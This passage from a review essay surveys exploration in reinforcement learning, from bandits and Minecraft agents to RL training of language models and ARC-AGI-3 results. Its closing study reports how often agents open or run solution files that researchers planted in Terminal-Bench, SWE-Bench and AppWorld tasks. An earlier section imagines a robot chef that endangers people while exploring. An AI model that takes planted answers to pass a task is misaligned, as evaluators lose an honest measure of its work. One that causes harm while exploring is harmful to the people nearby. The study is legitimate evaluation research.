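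This may also help explain the study's most surprising result. When Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to maximise reward only within the current episode, it did about as well on the bandit as before. They suggest that the language model's estimates vary from one context to another, as if it were sampling from a range of plausible values, which would imitate Thompson sampling. They acknowledge that no theory yet supports this. Whatever the mechanism, the behaviour gathers information but isn't instrumental information-seeking, because training gave no credit for using the information later. On Frozen Lake, where a discovery takes several steps, the same change reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

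The more serious limitation is that the agent did not collect its own training data. Rentschler and Roberts generated it in advance by choosing actions uniformly at random, and they also filled the agent's record with random experience before each test. Random choices soon try all three arms, and they can reach a goal on a grid of 16 squares often enough to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns a reward, the same procedure would give the agent very little to learn from. The study is good evidence that a trained agent can explore new tasks without an intrinsic reward. But we can learn almost nothing from it about how a learner gets its first successes when rewards are rare, because the researchers supplied that exploration themselves.

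### When exploring costs something first

Even when rewards are frequent, training an agent on its total score can teach it not to explore. Norman and Clune (2023) point out in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that exploration often raises the score only if the agent then makes good use of what it finds, which an untrained agent can't do.

The slot machines with arms A and B show why. Suppose an agent tries B first, then picks the better arm on each of the nine remaining pulls with probability q. Its expected total is 3.2 + 4.5q, so trying B beats the safe total of 6 only if q is above 0.62. A new network that chooses at random has q = 0.5 and averages 5.45. Training therefore steers it away from B, so it stops getting the experience it needs to learn to use the result of trying B.

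Norman and Clune found this failure in practice. In one test, the first arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the others averaged 0, though in each task some were much better. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm, for a total of 50 over 100 pulls. Thompson sampling averaged 123.3. When the first arm gave no reward, RL² explored well, even though that version of the task offers less reward overall. In another test, a maze had three places to visit, each with a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise giving −1. RL² learned to spin on the spot. HyperX, a related method that adds a novelty bonus which fades to zero during training, averaged only 0.07, so a bonus of this kind does not reliably fix the problem.

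Their own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy tries to get the highest reward in a single episode, using what the explore policy has found. The explore policy gets credit when the exploit policy's next episode beats the best one so far, and it isn't penalized for low scores in its own episodes. After training, the program determines how many episodes to explore before switching to the exploit policy. First-Explore scored 127.7 on the slot machines and 0.47 in the maze, where the average score can't exceed 0.64.

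The explore policy's training signal is close to the value of information, measured in external reward. First-Explore therefore trains instrumental information-seeking directly, without rewarding novelty or surprise. One drawback is that penalties barely affect the explore policy. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people or damages the kitchen while trying out a recipe. The explore policy is also trained only to improve the next episode, so training doesn't encourage discoveries that would help only with later exploration.

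They add that AdA always maximised its reward in the current episode, so its success may depend on tasks where exploring loses little reward. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) warns of the same collapse into greedy behaviour in language models that learn to reason, and describes a simpler remedy, which is to reward only the last episode of a block during training so that the agent can explore in the earlier ones.

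### Language agents with three attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on blocks of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection that it can read during the next one. An action gets credit for success on later attempts as well as the current one. With their usual discount factor of 0.6 per attempt, a success on the second attempt counts for 0.6 at the start of the first, and a success on the third counts for 0.36.

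The table compares their method, LaMer, with the strongest ordinary method, which trained on independent attempts. It shows the percentage of tasks each solved within one attempt and within three.

| Task | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | LaMer, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, 3 attempts | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
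| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, agents trained with LaMer did worse than ordinarily trained agents on the first attempt but much better by the third, as one would expect if they were giving up some immediate success for information. LaMer agents also produced more varied sequences of actions. Both methods used the same number of attempts in training, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts could not run in parallel.

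Not all of the gain comes from exploration. In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, so its improvement probably comes from correcting bad plans rather than uncovering hidden facts. The form of the memory also mattered. LaMer solved 56.4% of Sokoban tasks within three tries when it kept only its written reflections, but 34.8%, fewer than the ordinary agent, when it kept only the raw record of its earlier attempts. The clearest sign of exploration is in Minesweeper, which hides information from the player and benefited most from a discount of 0.9, which gives later attempts more weight.

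### Exploration from a goal alone

Exploration can also come from the learning rule itself, without training on many tasks. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that explores effectively even though it gets only one goal, such as a position in a maze, and no reward of any kind. In earlier work, such agents learned to handle objects with a robot arm before ever reaching the goal.

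The agent learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for each situation s, in such a way that situations that tend to follow one another get similar lists. Its policy then chooses actions that seem likely to lead to the goal g. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how well the lists have been learned, this is the same as maximising a sum of hidden rewards:

hidden reward for a situation = ψ(s) · ψ(g)

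The product is large when the two lists are alike. At first all the lists are nearly the same, so the agent treats every place as if it were close to the goal. Suppose two corridors both start with a similarity to the goal of 0.9, and the agent searches the left one without success. Training makes the lists for places in that corridor differ so that the agent can tell them apart, and this shrinks the part they share with the goal's list. Their similarity to the goal falls towards zero while the right corridor's is still 0.9, so the agent goes right. Once it finds the goal, the lists for places along the successful route become more like the goal's list, and the agent keeps using that route. The same pattern appeared in a simplified version that used tables instead of neural networks.

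Like the diver who assumes treasure until proved wrong, the agent treats every unexplored place as a possible goal. Whether this mechanism involves an intrinsic reward depends on the definition. The agent computes the hidden reward from its own experience, but no designer added that reward, and it measures resemblance to the goal rather than novelty. The agent also has to know what the goal looks like, and a player of Montezuma's Revenge who starts with only a score doesn't know that.

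### When the best reward differs from the goal

So far, the outer process has changed only the policy. It could also change the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, presented an early version of this idea, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it into what they call the optimal-reward framework. It separates two things that most work treats as one. Fitness, F, is what the designer or evolution wants, such as the amount of food eaten in a lifetime. The reward, r, is what the agent learns from. The best reward is

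r* = the r that maximises expected F(h)

where h is everything that happens when a particular agent, learning from r, lives in an environment drawn at random from some collection. One of the candidates for r is fitness itself, so the best reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly. The question is whether some other reward does better.

In one of their experiments, an agent lives for 10,000 steps in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The agent's fitness is the number of worms it eats. It learns a model of this world and plans carefully with it, but doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

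Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same square. The second term pays 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.5 after 2 steps and 0.99 after 100.

| Reward | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Eating only (β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0) | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent acts at random | 60.5 |
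| Best found (β₁ = 0.147, β₂ = 0.989) | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck after its first worm, because its model kept predicting food where it had found some before. An agent whose reward included the recency term kept checking the corridors one after another throughout its life. The best reward consisted mostly of this term, although fitness depended only on the number of worms eaten.

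A second experiment produced something like play. The agent had to open boxes to get food, but for the first half of its life the boxes were empty. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger slightly less when a box was opening. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life practising with the boxes and was ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions made it open boxes even more often, but it spent too little time eating.

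These experiments show that selection for external success can favour an intrinsic reward, but not that it can create one from scratch. The researchers had already included the recency term and the state of the boxes among the reward's possible inputs, so the search only had to set the weights.

### A remedy for limited agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the worm experiment for longer and added an agent that remembers which corridors it has already checked. Rewarded only for eating, this agent found a worm about every 9 steps, while the forgetful agent with the best reward took about 13. Better memory therefore improved performance more than curiosity could, and it removed the problem that a recency reward corrects.

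In a separate experiment, the agent could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The recency reward helped considerably at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference with no planning, because the agent ignored every reward and moved at random. The benefit also disappeared at 8 steps or more, because no plan in this grid needs more than 8. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

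On this account, whether an intrinsic reward is worth having depends on the particular agent's weaknesses. Selection could equally well favour better memory or longer plans, if those don't require too many resources. Whether selection would keep a curiosity reward in a much more capable agent is a separate question.

### Did evolution give animals a curiosity reward?

Rentschler and Roberts write that no clear, biologically plausible mechanism rewards exploration directly, the way hunger or pain drives behaviour. They think animals may explore because they remember past experience and repeatedly face similar problems. Singh and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from older psychology experiments, in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new spaces. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that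 it leads to food or comfort. A signal that merely predicts food loses its appeal if food stops following it, but the chance to explore stays appealing even when no food follows.

Some of this evidence fits either view, because a policy of exploring that evolution had built in would also appear early in life and persist without food. Stronger evidence is that animals learn new behaviour in order to explore. Monkeys, for example, repeatedly press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Evolution can't have built in a habit of pressing that bar, so the view must have acted as a reward.

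Singh and colleagues also argue that intrinsic and external rewards differ only in degree. Eating is more closely connected with reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by maximising only its expected number of descendants. Animals lack that understanding, so they evolved to find intermediate things like eating and play rewarding.

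### Which intrinsic reward would selection favour?

If evolution did choose a reward for exploration, the best choice would depend on the animal's surroundings and on what exploration was for. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, generated many small environments that differed in size, randomness and the connections between places. In each one they ran agents with one of six intrinsic rewards:

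- novelty
- surprise
- information gain
- empowerment
- a reward for varied actions and outcomes
- a reward for rare places and for places that are hard to reach from elsewhere

They judged each agent by how well it discovered every place, learned an accurate model, and visited all places equally often. With few exceptions, information gain was best for the first two aims. Novelty was best for the third, which matters if food may later appear somewhere the agent has already been. The ranking of the rewards varied greatly between environments, but a combination of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three aims in every environment. It also did very well at collecting external reward. These agents kept an exact table of their small worlds, which makes information gain much easier to calculate than it would be for an animal or a neural network.

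Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, started from an animal's behaviour and asked which reward would reproduce it. They trained a simulated fruit fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards and no external one. Ten times a second, the fly chose among seven movements, such as going forward, turning hard left or grooming. The researchers compared the simulated fly with recordings of real flies walking on a ball in the dark. Activity in one region of a real fly's brain weakly predicts whether the fly will turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

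The skill-learning reward DIAYN gave the closest overall match. Its network contained a similar advance signal, and its different skills reproduced much of the variation in turning between individual flies. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that this variation helps a population of flies cover more ground.

DIAYN generally earned the least reward in Kayal and colleagues' key-and-door worlds, so the intrinsic reward that best imitates an animal may be a poor choice for an engineer. The match is also indirect evidence about motives. DIAYN is designed to produce a set of different policies, which gives it an advantage when the goal is to match variation between individuals. And a comparison among 20 intrinsic rewards can't show that flies have an intrinsic reward at all, since the varied turning might have evolved directly.

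### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. One of their examples is a squirrel that acts to eat as much food as possible. This implies that the squirrel needs no separate motive to investigate a new tree, because squirrels that never investigate find less food.

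The results of RL² and AdA partly support the idea. But *First-Explore* shows that an agent can fail to learn the behaviour its reward favours. The total reward over 100 pulls strongly favoured exploring, yet RL² reached only 50 when more than 120 was possible.

The worm experiment raises another difficulty. A reward for food alone produced an agent that nearly starved, while a reward made up mostly of recency fed it well. A defender can reply that the agent was badly designed, and the agent with a better memory supports this, since it did best of all on food alone. A defender can also say that the recency term is itself part of a reward, so reward was still enough. But this second reply makes the hypothesis compatible with both outcomes, an agent with a curiosity drive and an agent without one, and it then can't help to decide between them. (Satinder Singh is an author of both the hypothesis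 and the worm experiment.)

*Re-biologizing RL* (2025) compares reward with evolutionary fitness to question a related assumption, that a single number can express everything an agent aims at. It also argues that reinforcement learning lacks a formal account of what an agent is, and that evolutionary ideas alone can't supply one. The boundary of the agent matters for the squirrel because, as Singh and colleagues point out, all of an animal's reward signals arise inside its own body, including those for food. Evolution therefore had to build in even the squirrel's reward for eating, and it could have built in a reward for looking around in the same way.

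## Do learned world models, human data and large pretrained models remove the need?

An agent that starts out knowing how people act, or what usually follows from an action, has less to discover for itself. Minecraft, a video game about mining and building, is a good test of whether such knowledge can replace an exploration bonus, because three agents have mined diamonds in it with very different amounts of human help.

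Minecraft generates a new world of one-metre blocks for each game. Before mining a diamond, a player must obtain eleven other things: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot and an iron pickaxe. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. A player acting at random usually fails to get the log, because breaking one off a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. If the player attacks half the time, the probability of doing that is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

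### Seventy thousand hours of other people's play

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a policy to imitate Minecraft videos that players had put online. The videos show the screen but not the keys pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their actions. They trained a network on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then used it to label 70,000 hours of web video for the policy to imitate. Without any reward, the policy chopped down trees and sometimes made a crafting table, though it made only 0.19 tables an hour, against 5.44 for the paid players.

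The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a diamond pickaxe as the goal and a reward for each useful item on the way. A stone pickaxe earned 1, an iron pickaxe 4 and each diamond 8/3. Training of this kind usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions:

H = −sum over a of π(a | s) × log π(a | s)

Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the imitation policy. When the agent has no reason yet to prefer one action, the penalty makes it act like a person instead of at random. OpenAI, where the team worked, says in its summary that imitating people is likely to be much more helpful than acting randomly. The penalty shrinks during training, so the agent can eventually depart from human habits.

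| Starting point | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|
| Random weights, entropy bonus | Almost nothing, not even logs reliably |
| Imitation of all the web video, with the penalty | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| The same, plus extra imitation of early-game videos | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |
| As in the row above, but without the penalty | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

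Each row comes from a single training run, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The agent in the last row probably forgot how to make a pickaxe while it was still learning to chop wood. Baker and colleagues think the imitation policy in the second row smelted iron so rarely, even when it had the right materials, that training had no successes to reinforce.

### A diamond without human data

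DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer agent, used no recordings. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained ten copies from scratch, and every copy found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the three other algorithms they tested found any. Even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of its games.

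The agent explored crudely, by keeping its choice of actions slightly random. It had an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.0003, and the program always spread 1% of the probability evenly over all actions. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, so the agent received a bonus of about 0.0002 for it, compared with a reward of 1 for each new item. Such a small bonus matters mainly where the agent expects much the same reward whatever it does. Kayal and colleagues count an entropy term as an intrinsic reward, but it rewards variety in the actions regardless of what they reveal.

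This was sufficient partly because the rewards were frequent and the controls were simplified. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of the twelve items in a game, so it never had to go far without a signal. Crafting took a single command, and blocks were easier to break. With the same help, plain PPO averaged 5.1, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3. Baker and colleagues' agent, with random weights and ordinary controls, made very little progress. The easier controls and frequent rewards probably account for much of the early progress, and the world model for much of the rest.

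Plan2Explore uses its world model to seek out situations the model cannot yet predict, but DreamerV3 uses its model only to learn how to earn reward from imagined experience. This helps DreamerV3 learn more from each rare success, but it doesn't make the first success more likely. On the Atari games, which had no added milestones, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall! after 200 million frames.

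### Learning only from recordings

Dreamer 4 never played Minecraft during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players. It learned a world model from the recordings, then a policy that imitated the players, and finally improved this policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. This last stage rewarded the agent for completing any of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, which the researchers had marked in the recordings. It used no entropy bonus, and a penalty kept the policy close to the imitation policy.

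The imagined practice began at moments in the recordings. If a player had once stood underground with an iron pickaxe, the agent could start there without first learning how to get the pickaxe. This gave it much the same advantage as resetting a simulator to a promising situation, except that people had found these situations.

When tested in the real game, Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 games, and the imitation policy obtained none. Practice in imagination also raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 17% to 29%. But the agent followed a list of 25 instructions that the researchers had written, from "mine logs" to "mine diamonds". An imitation policy trained without task instructions made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games, compared with 17% for the one trained with them. For making iron pickaxes, knowing what to attempt next therefore mattered more than the extra practice.

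| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 70,000 hours of video, about 2,000 hours with recorded actions | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions |
| The agent's own play | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | None |
| Source of varied actions | Closeness to a human-like policy | Entropy bonus and 1% random actions | Closeness to a human-like policy |
| Rewarded steps | 15 items | 12 items | 20 tasks |
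| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% of 10-minute games | 0.4% of games of up to 30 minutes | 0.7% of 60-minute games |

The success rates are not comparable, because the controls and the length of the games differed. None of the three agents received a reward for novelty, surprise, information or control, so a capable agent in a large open world can do without such rewards. But people had divided each agent's task into rewarded steps, and these experiments do not show that any of the agents would find a diamond if only the diamond were rewarded.

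The recordings also contain the results of other people's exploration, so an agent that imitates them benefits from human curiosity without having any of its own. For example, somebody once put iron ore in a furnace to see what would happen, and millions of players have since done the same.

### Asking a language model what is worth trying

Written text holds similar knowledge, which language models can use to guide an agent's learning. ELLM (2023) gives a language model a description of the agent's situation, asks for sensible goals, and rewards the agent when a description of what it has just done matches one of them. OMNI (2023) favours training tasks on which the agent is making learning progress and drops those that a language model rates as uninteresting, such as trivial variations on what the agent can already do. SENSEI (2025) shows pairs of images to a model that handles both pictures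 and text, asks which is more interesting, and trains a reward function on the answers.

Such advice helps with the noisy-TV problem, since a language model is unlikely to recommend watching static. It changes which behaviour the intrinsic reward encourages, but does not make the reward unnecessary. OMNI still measures learning progress, and SENSEI adds a bonus for disagreement among world models, because general knowledge about what people find interesting does not include what a particular agent has yet to learn. The advice is also likely to be worst in places unlike anything people have written about, which is where an agent most needs it.

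A language model can also act directly. Hafner and colleagues note that Voyager, a Minecraft agent that calls a language model, obtained items about as advanced as DreamerV3's. Voyager used commands that engineers had written for the game, so it did not have to learn how to hold down a key.

### Sixteen attempts at a problem

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to include Dreamer 4, compares that agent's training to that of language models, which learn first from a large and varied body of human data, then by reinforcement learning on their own output. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer, which gives a simple external reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues apply the standard reinforcement learning terms to language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The situation is the question plus the text so far, each action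 adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward is typically zero until the answer is complete.

This is a sparse reward at the end of a chain that may run to thousands of steps. A program choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer once in 10²⁵ attempts. Reinforcement learning works here only because the base model (the model before this training) already writes sensible text and sometimes gets the answer right.

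How often it does so is critical. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%, and it would need about 1,700 attempts to reach 81%.

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows why a single success matters so much. It generates a group of answers to the same question and gives each one a score:

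score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

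### Entropy collapse

Training on rewards can also reduce the variety that it depends on. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes entropy collapse as early convergence that makes a model overconfident and reduces its ability to explore. The process reinforces itself because the model tries a successful approach more often, which leaves it fewer chances to find out whether another would work.

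Suppose a model uses method A on 90% of attempts and method B on 10%. The entropy of this choice is 0.47 bits. Easy problems reward A, and after training the model uses it 99% of the time, which lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. If the model is then given a problem that only B can solve, the chance that it tries B at least once in 16 attempts is 15%, down from 81% before training.

The obvious remedy, an entropy bonus, is weak. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *CDE* that the bonus depends only on the probabilities at each step, not on which token the model picks, so it cannot single out a confident mistake. They also cite studies that found little benefit from it in training language models.

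### New solutions or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the study by Yue and colleagues (2025) that started much of the argument. In that study, standard training often improved pass@1, but with many attempts per problem, the base model did as well as the trained one and sometimes better. On this view, training makes a model quicker to produce solutions it could already find, but somewhat reduces their variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) cites the same pattern and still calls the question debated.

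*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, using both theory and experiments. It claims that training improves the model at small steps it can already manage some of the time, and that the model then combines these steps into long solutions it did not produce before. The paper on curriculum learning reaches a similar conclusion. Standard training cannot extend a model's abilities using problems on which every attempt fails, because they produce no learning signal, but the paper argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can.

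The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a solution has five independent steps and the base model gets each right 25% of the time, it completes all five about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the trained model completes all five 59% of the time. The base model would also succeed given several thousand attempts, so pass@k at a large enough k shows no new ability. But with ten such steps, the base model would succeed about once in a million attempts and the trained one 35% of the time. A model that gives every token some probability can in principle produce any answer, so saying that a base model "could already find" a solution means little without a limit on the number of attempts.

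Training brings a large gain at the number of attempts people normally use. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, a base model with 4 billion parameters solved 8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, with 16 attempts at each. After GRPO training, it solved 42% with 16 attempts and about 21% with one. Some of the improvement may come from learning to present answers in the expected form, but a model that had only learned to find its old solutions in fewer attempts would still be very useful.

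### Exploration bonuses for language models

Several groups have added intrinsic rewards to this training. Dai and colleagues first tried converting each answer into a numerical summary, sorting the summaries into cells and counting how many fell into each. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, measures how unlikely an answer was under the model's own policy:

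bonus = −(1/T) × sum over the T tokens of log π(token)

A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 contributes 3. Without a limit, nonsense would earn the largest bonus, so the program caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the external reward. A correct answer reached by an unusual route then earns more than one reached by the usual route, and a wrong answer is penalized more if the model gave it confidently.

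The bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. When it stayed at full strength throughout, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without it, and pass@16 fell on all three tests for which the paper reports it. The researchers also tried a bonus for disagreement among several estimates of the expected reward. It raised the average for PPO from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 estimates but made almost no difference with two.

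*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards novelty only in correct answers. A correct answer gets a larger reward the less it resembles the model's recent correct answers to the same question. When every attempt at a question fails, the program picks a partial answer in which the model was relatively certain of its words, and later attempts continue from there. This resembles Go-Explore, and restoring an earlier situation is trivial here because it is only text. The table shows averages over six mathematics tests for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

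| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| With restarts from partial answers only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| With the novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| With both | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| With both, and a bonus five times as large | 41.6% | 60.9% |

On a second model the gains were smaller, from 57.9% to 58.9% with one attempt and from 77.2% to 79.8% with 16. Some of the more striking results are also based on few problems. For instance, the 20-point improvement within 16 attempts on the 2024 AIME is a difference of six problems out of 30.

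These gains are useful but modest compared with what ordinary training achieves from the same kind of base model. Dai and colleagues' base model averaged 9.2%, GRPO added 39 points, and the bonus added 2.4. As in the Atari games, a bonus that is too large or lasts too long pulls the agent away from its task.

### At the edge of what a model can do

Pretraining makes exploration easy on tasks the base model occasionally solves, but exploration remains hard on other tasks. At a success rate of one in a million, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct answer. *ExTra*'s novelty bonus doesn't help there because it applies only to correct answers. Restarting from a partial answer might help, but the model's uncertainty is a weak guide to which one to choose, since its correlation with the later success rate was only −0.23.

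World models have a similar limit. In one test, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model only on video of Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and it poorly predicted scenes in the Nether, a lava-filled underworld. When they added video of the Nether and a third region, without any record of the players' actions there, the model achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that a full record of actions would have brought. Video alone provided most of the benefit in this test, but someone had to explore those regions to record it.

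Scale therefore moves the exploration problem to the limit of what a model can already do, and that limit can move a long way. Each skill a model learns makes some harder problem solvable once in a few dozen attempts, and ordinary training can then raise the success rate without any reward for novelty. This requires a supply of problems at the right level of difficulty. In Minecraft, researchers wrote the sequence of problems by hand, and they list discovering such goals automatically as future work.

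## Do language-model agents explore unfamiliar environments?

People have written so much about mathematics, programming and Minecraft that a language model's success in them is little evidence of how it would explore an environment nobody has described. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this with new games that come with no instructions or stated goal. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use up to seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any square. It has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

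The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so an agent can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers checked that a million random actions would not complete any level after the first.

The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of actions the agent needs with the median for people who completed the level. The agent can think for any length of time between actions, but every action counts, so trying everything blindly lowers the score even if the agent eventually wins. The scoring therefore rewards instrumental information-seeking. A curiosity drive would lower the score whenever it led the agent to keep exploring after it had learned enough to win.

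### From under 1% to 100%

The foundation tested the games on 458 members of the public, and people could solve every game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.51%. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead with 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model got through some early levels but then committed to a wrong sub-goal.

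GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

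ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
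| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has learned a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they won.

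Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter, but 62.7% at its highest setting with the standard harness. An agent that forgets what its experiments showed has to repeat them. Sorg and colleagues' forgetful worm-hunting agent had a similar weakness.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues improved older models without changing their weights. Their harness, Schema, makes the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it has observed, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the harness scored about 99% on the public games, but the official scores use different games. Fable 5, the stronger model, also replayed any game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80. Still, the gap between 1.5% and 99% suggests that Opus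 4.8 had failed mainly because it used its observations poorly.

These results show that the best agents can explore an unfamiliar game efficiently when exploring serves a goal, even one they must work out for themselves. But we can't tell from the scores how the companies trained the models, so exploration bonuses during training may have helped. The companies may also have trained on similar games, as the foundation believes happened with its two earlier tests. Not all models explore this well. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, at 2.8%.

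Each game is also designed for a person to solve in about 20 minutes, and its rules involve no chance. An agent that recognises a puzzle can safely assume that there is a goal and that most of what it sees matters, whereas most of what an agent sees in an ordinary workplace is irrelevant to its task.

### Answers left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested what agents do when they come across something useful that they were not looking for. The researchers planted a complete solution to each task in the agent's surroundings, using three sets of tasks. In Terminal-Bench, where agents do jobs through a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench, where they repair real software, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for everyday errands such as sending messages,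 the list of available commands included one described as returning the complete solution.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which the solution appeared on the agent's screen, followed by the percentage in which the agent opened, ran or otherwise used it.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 found, 37 used | 98 found, 17 used | 98 found, 0.5 used |
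| GLM-4.7 | 79 found, 50 used | 53 found, 6 used | 100 found, 0.3 used |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 80 found, 50 used | 94 found, 15 used | 91 found, 6 used |

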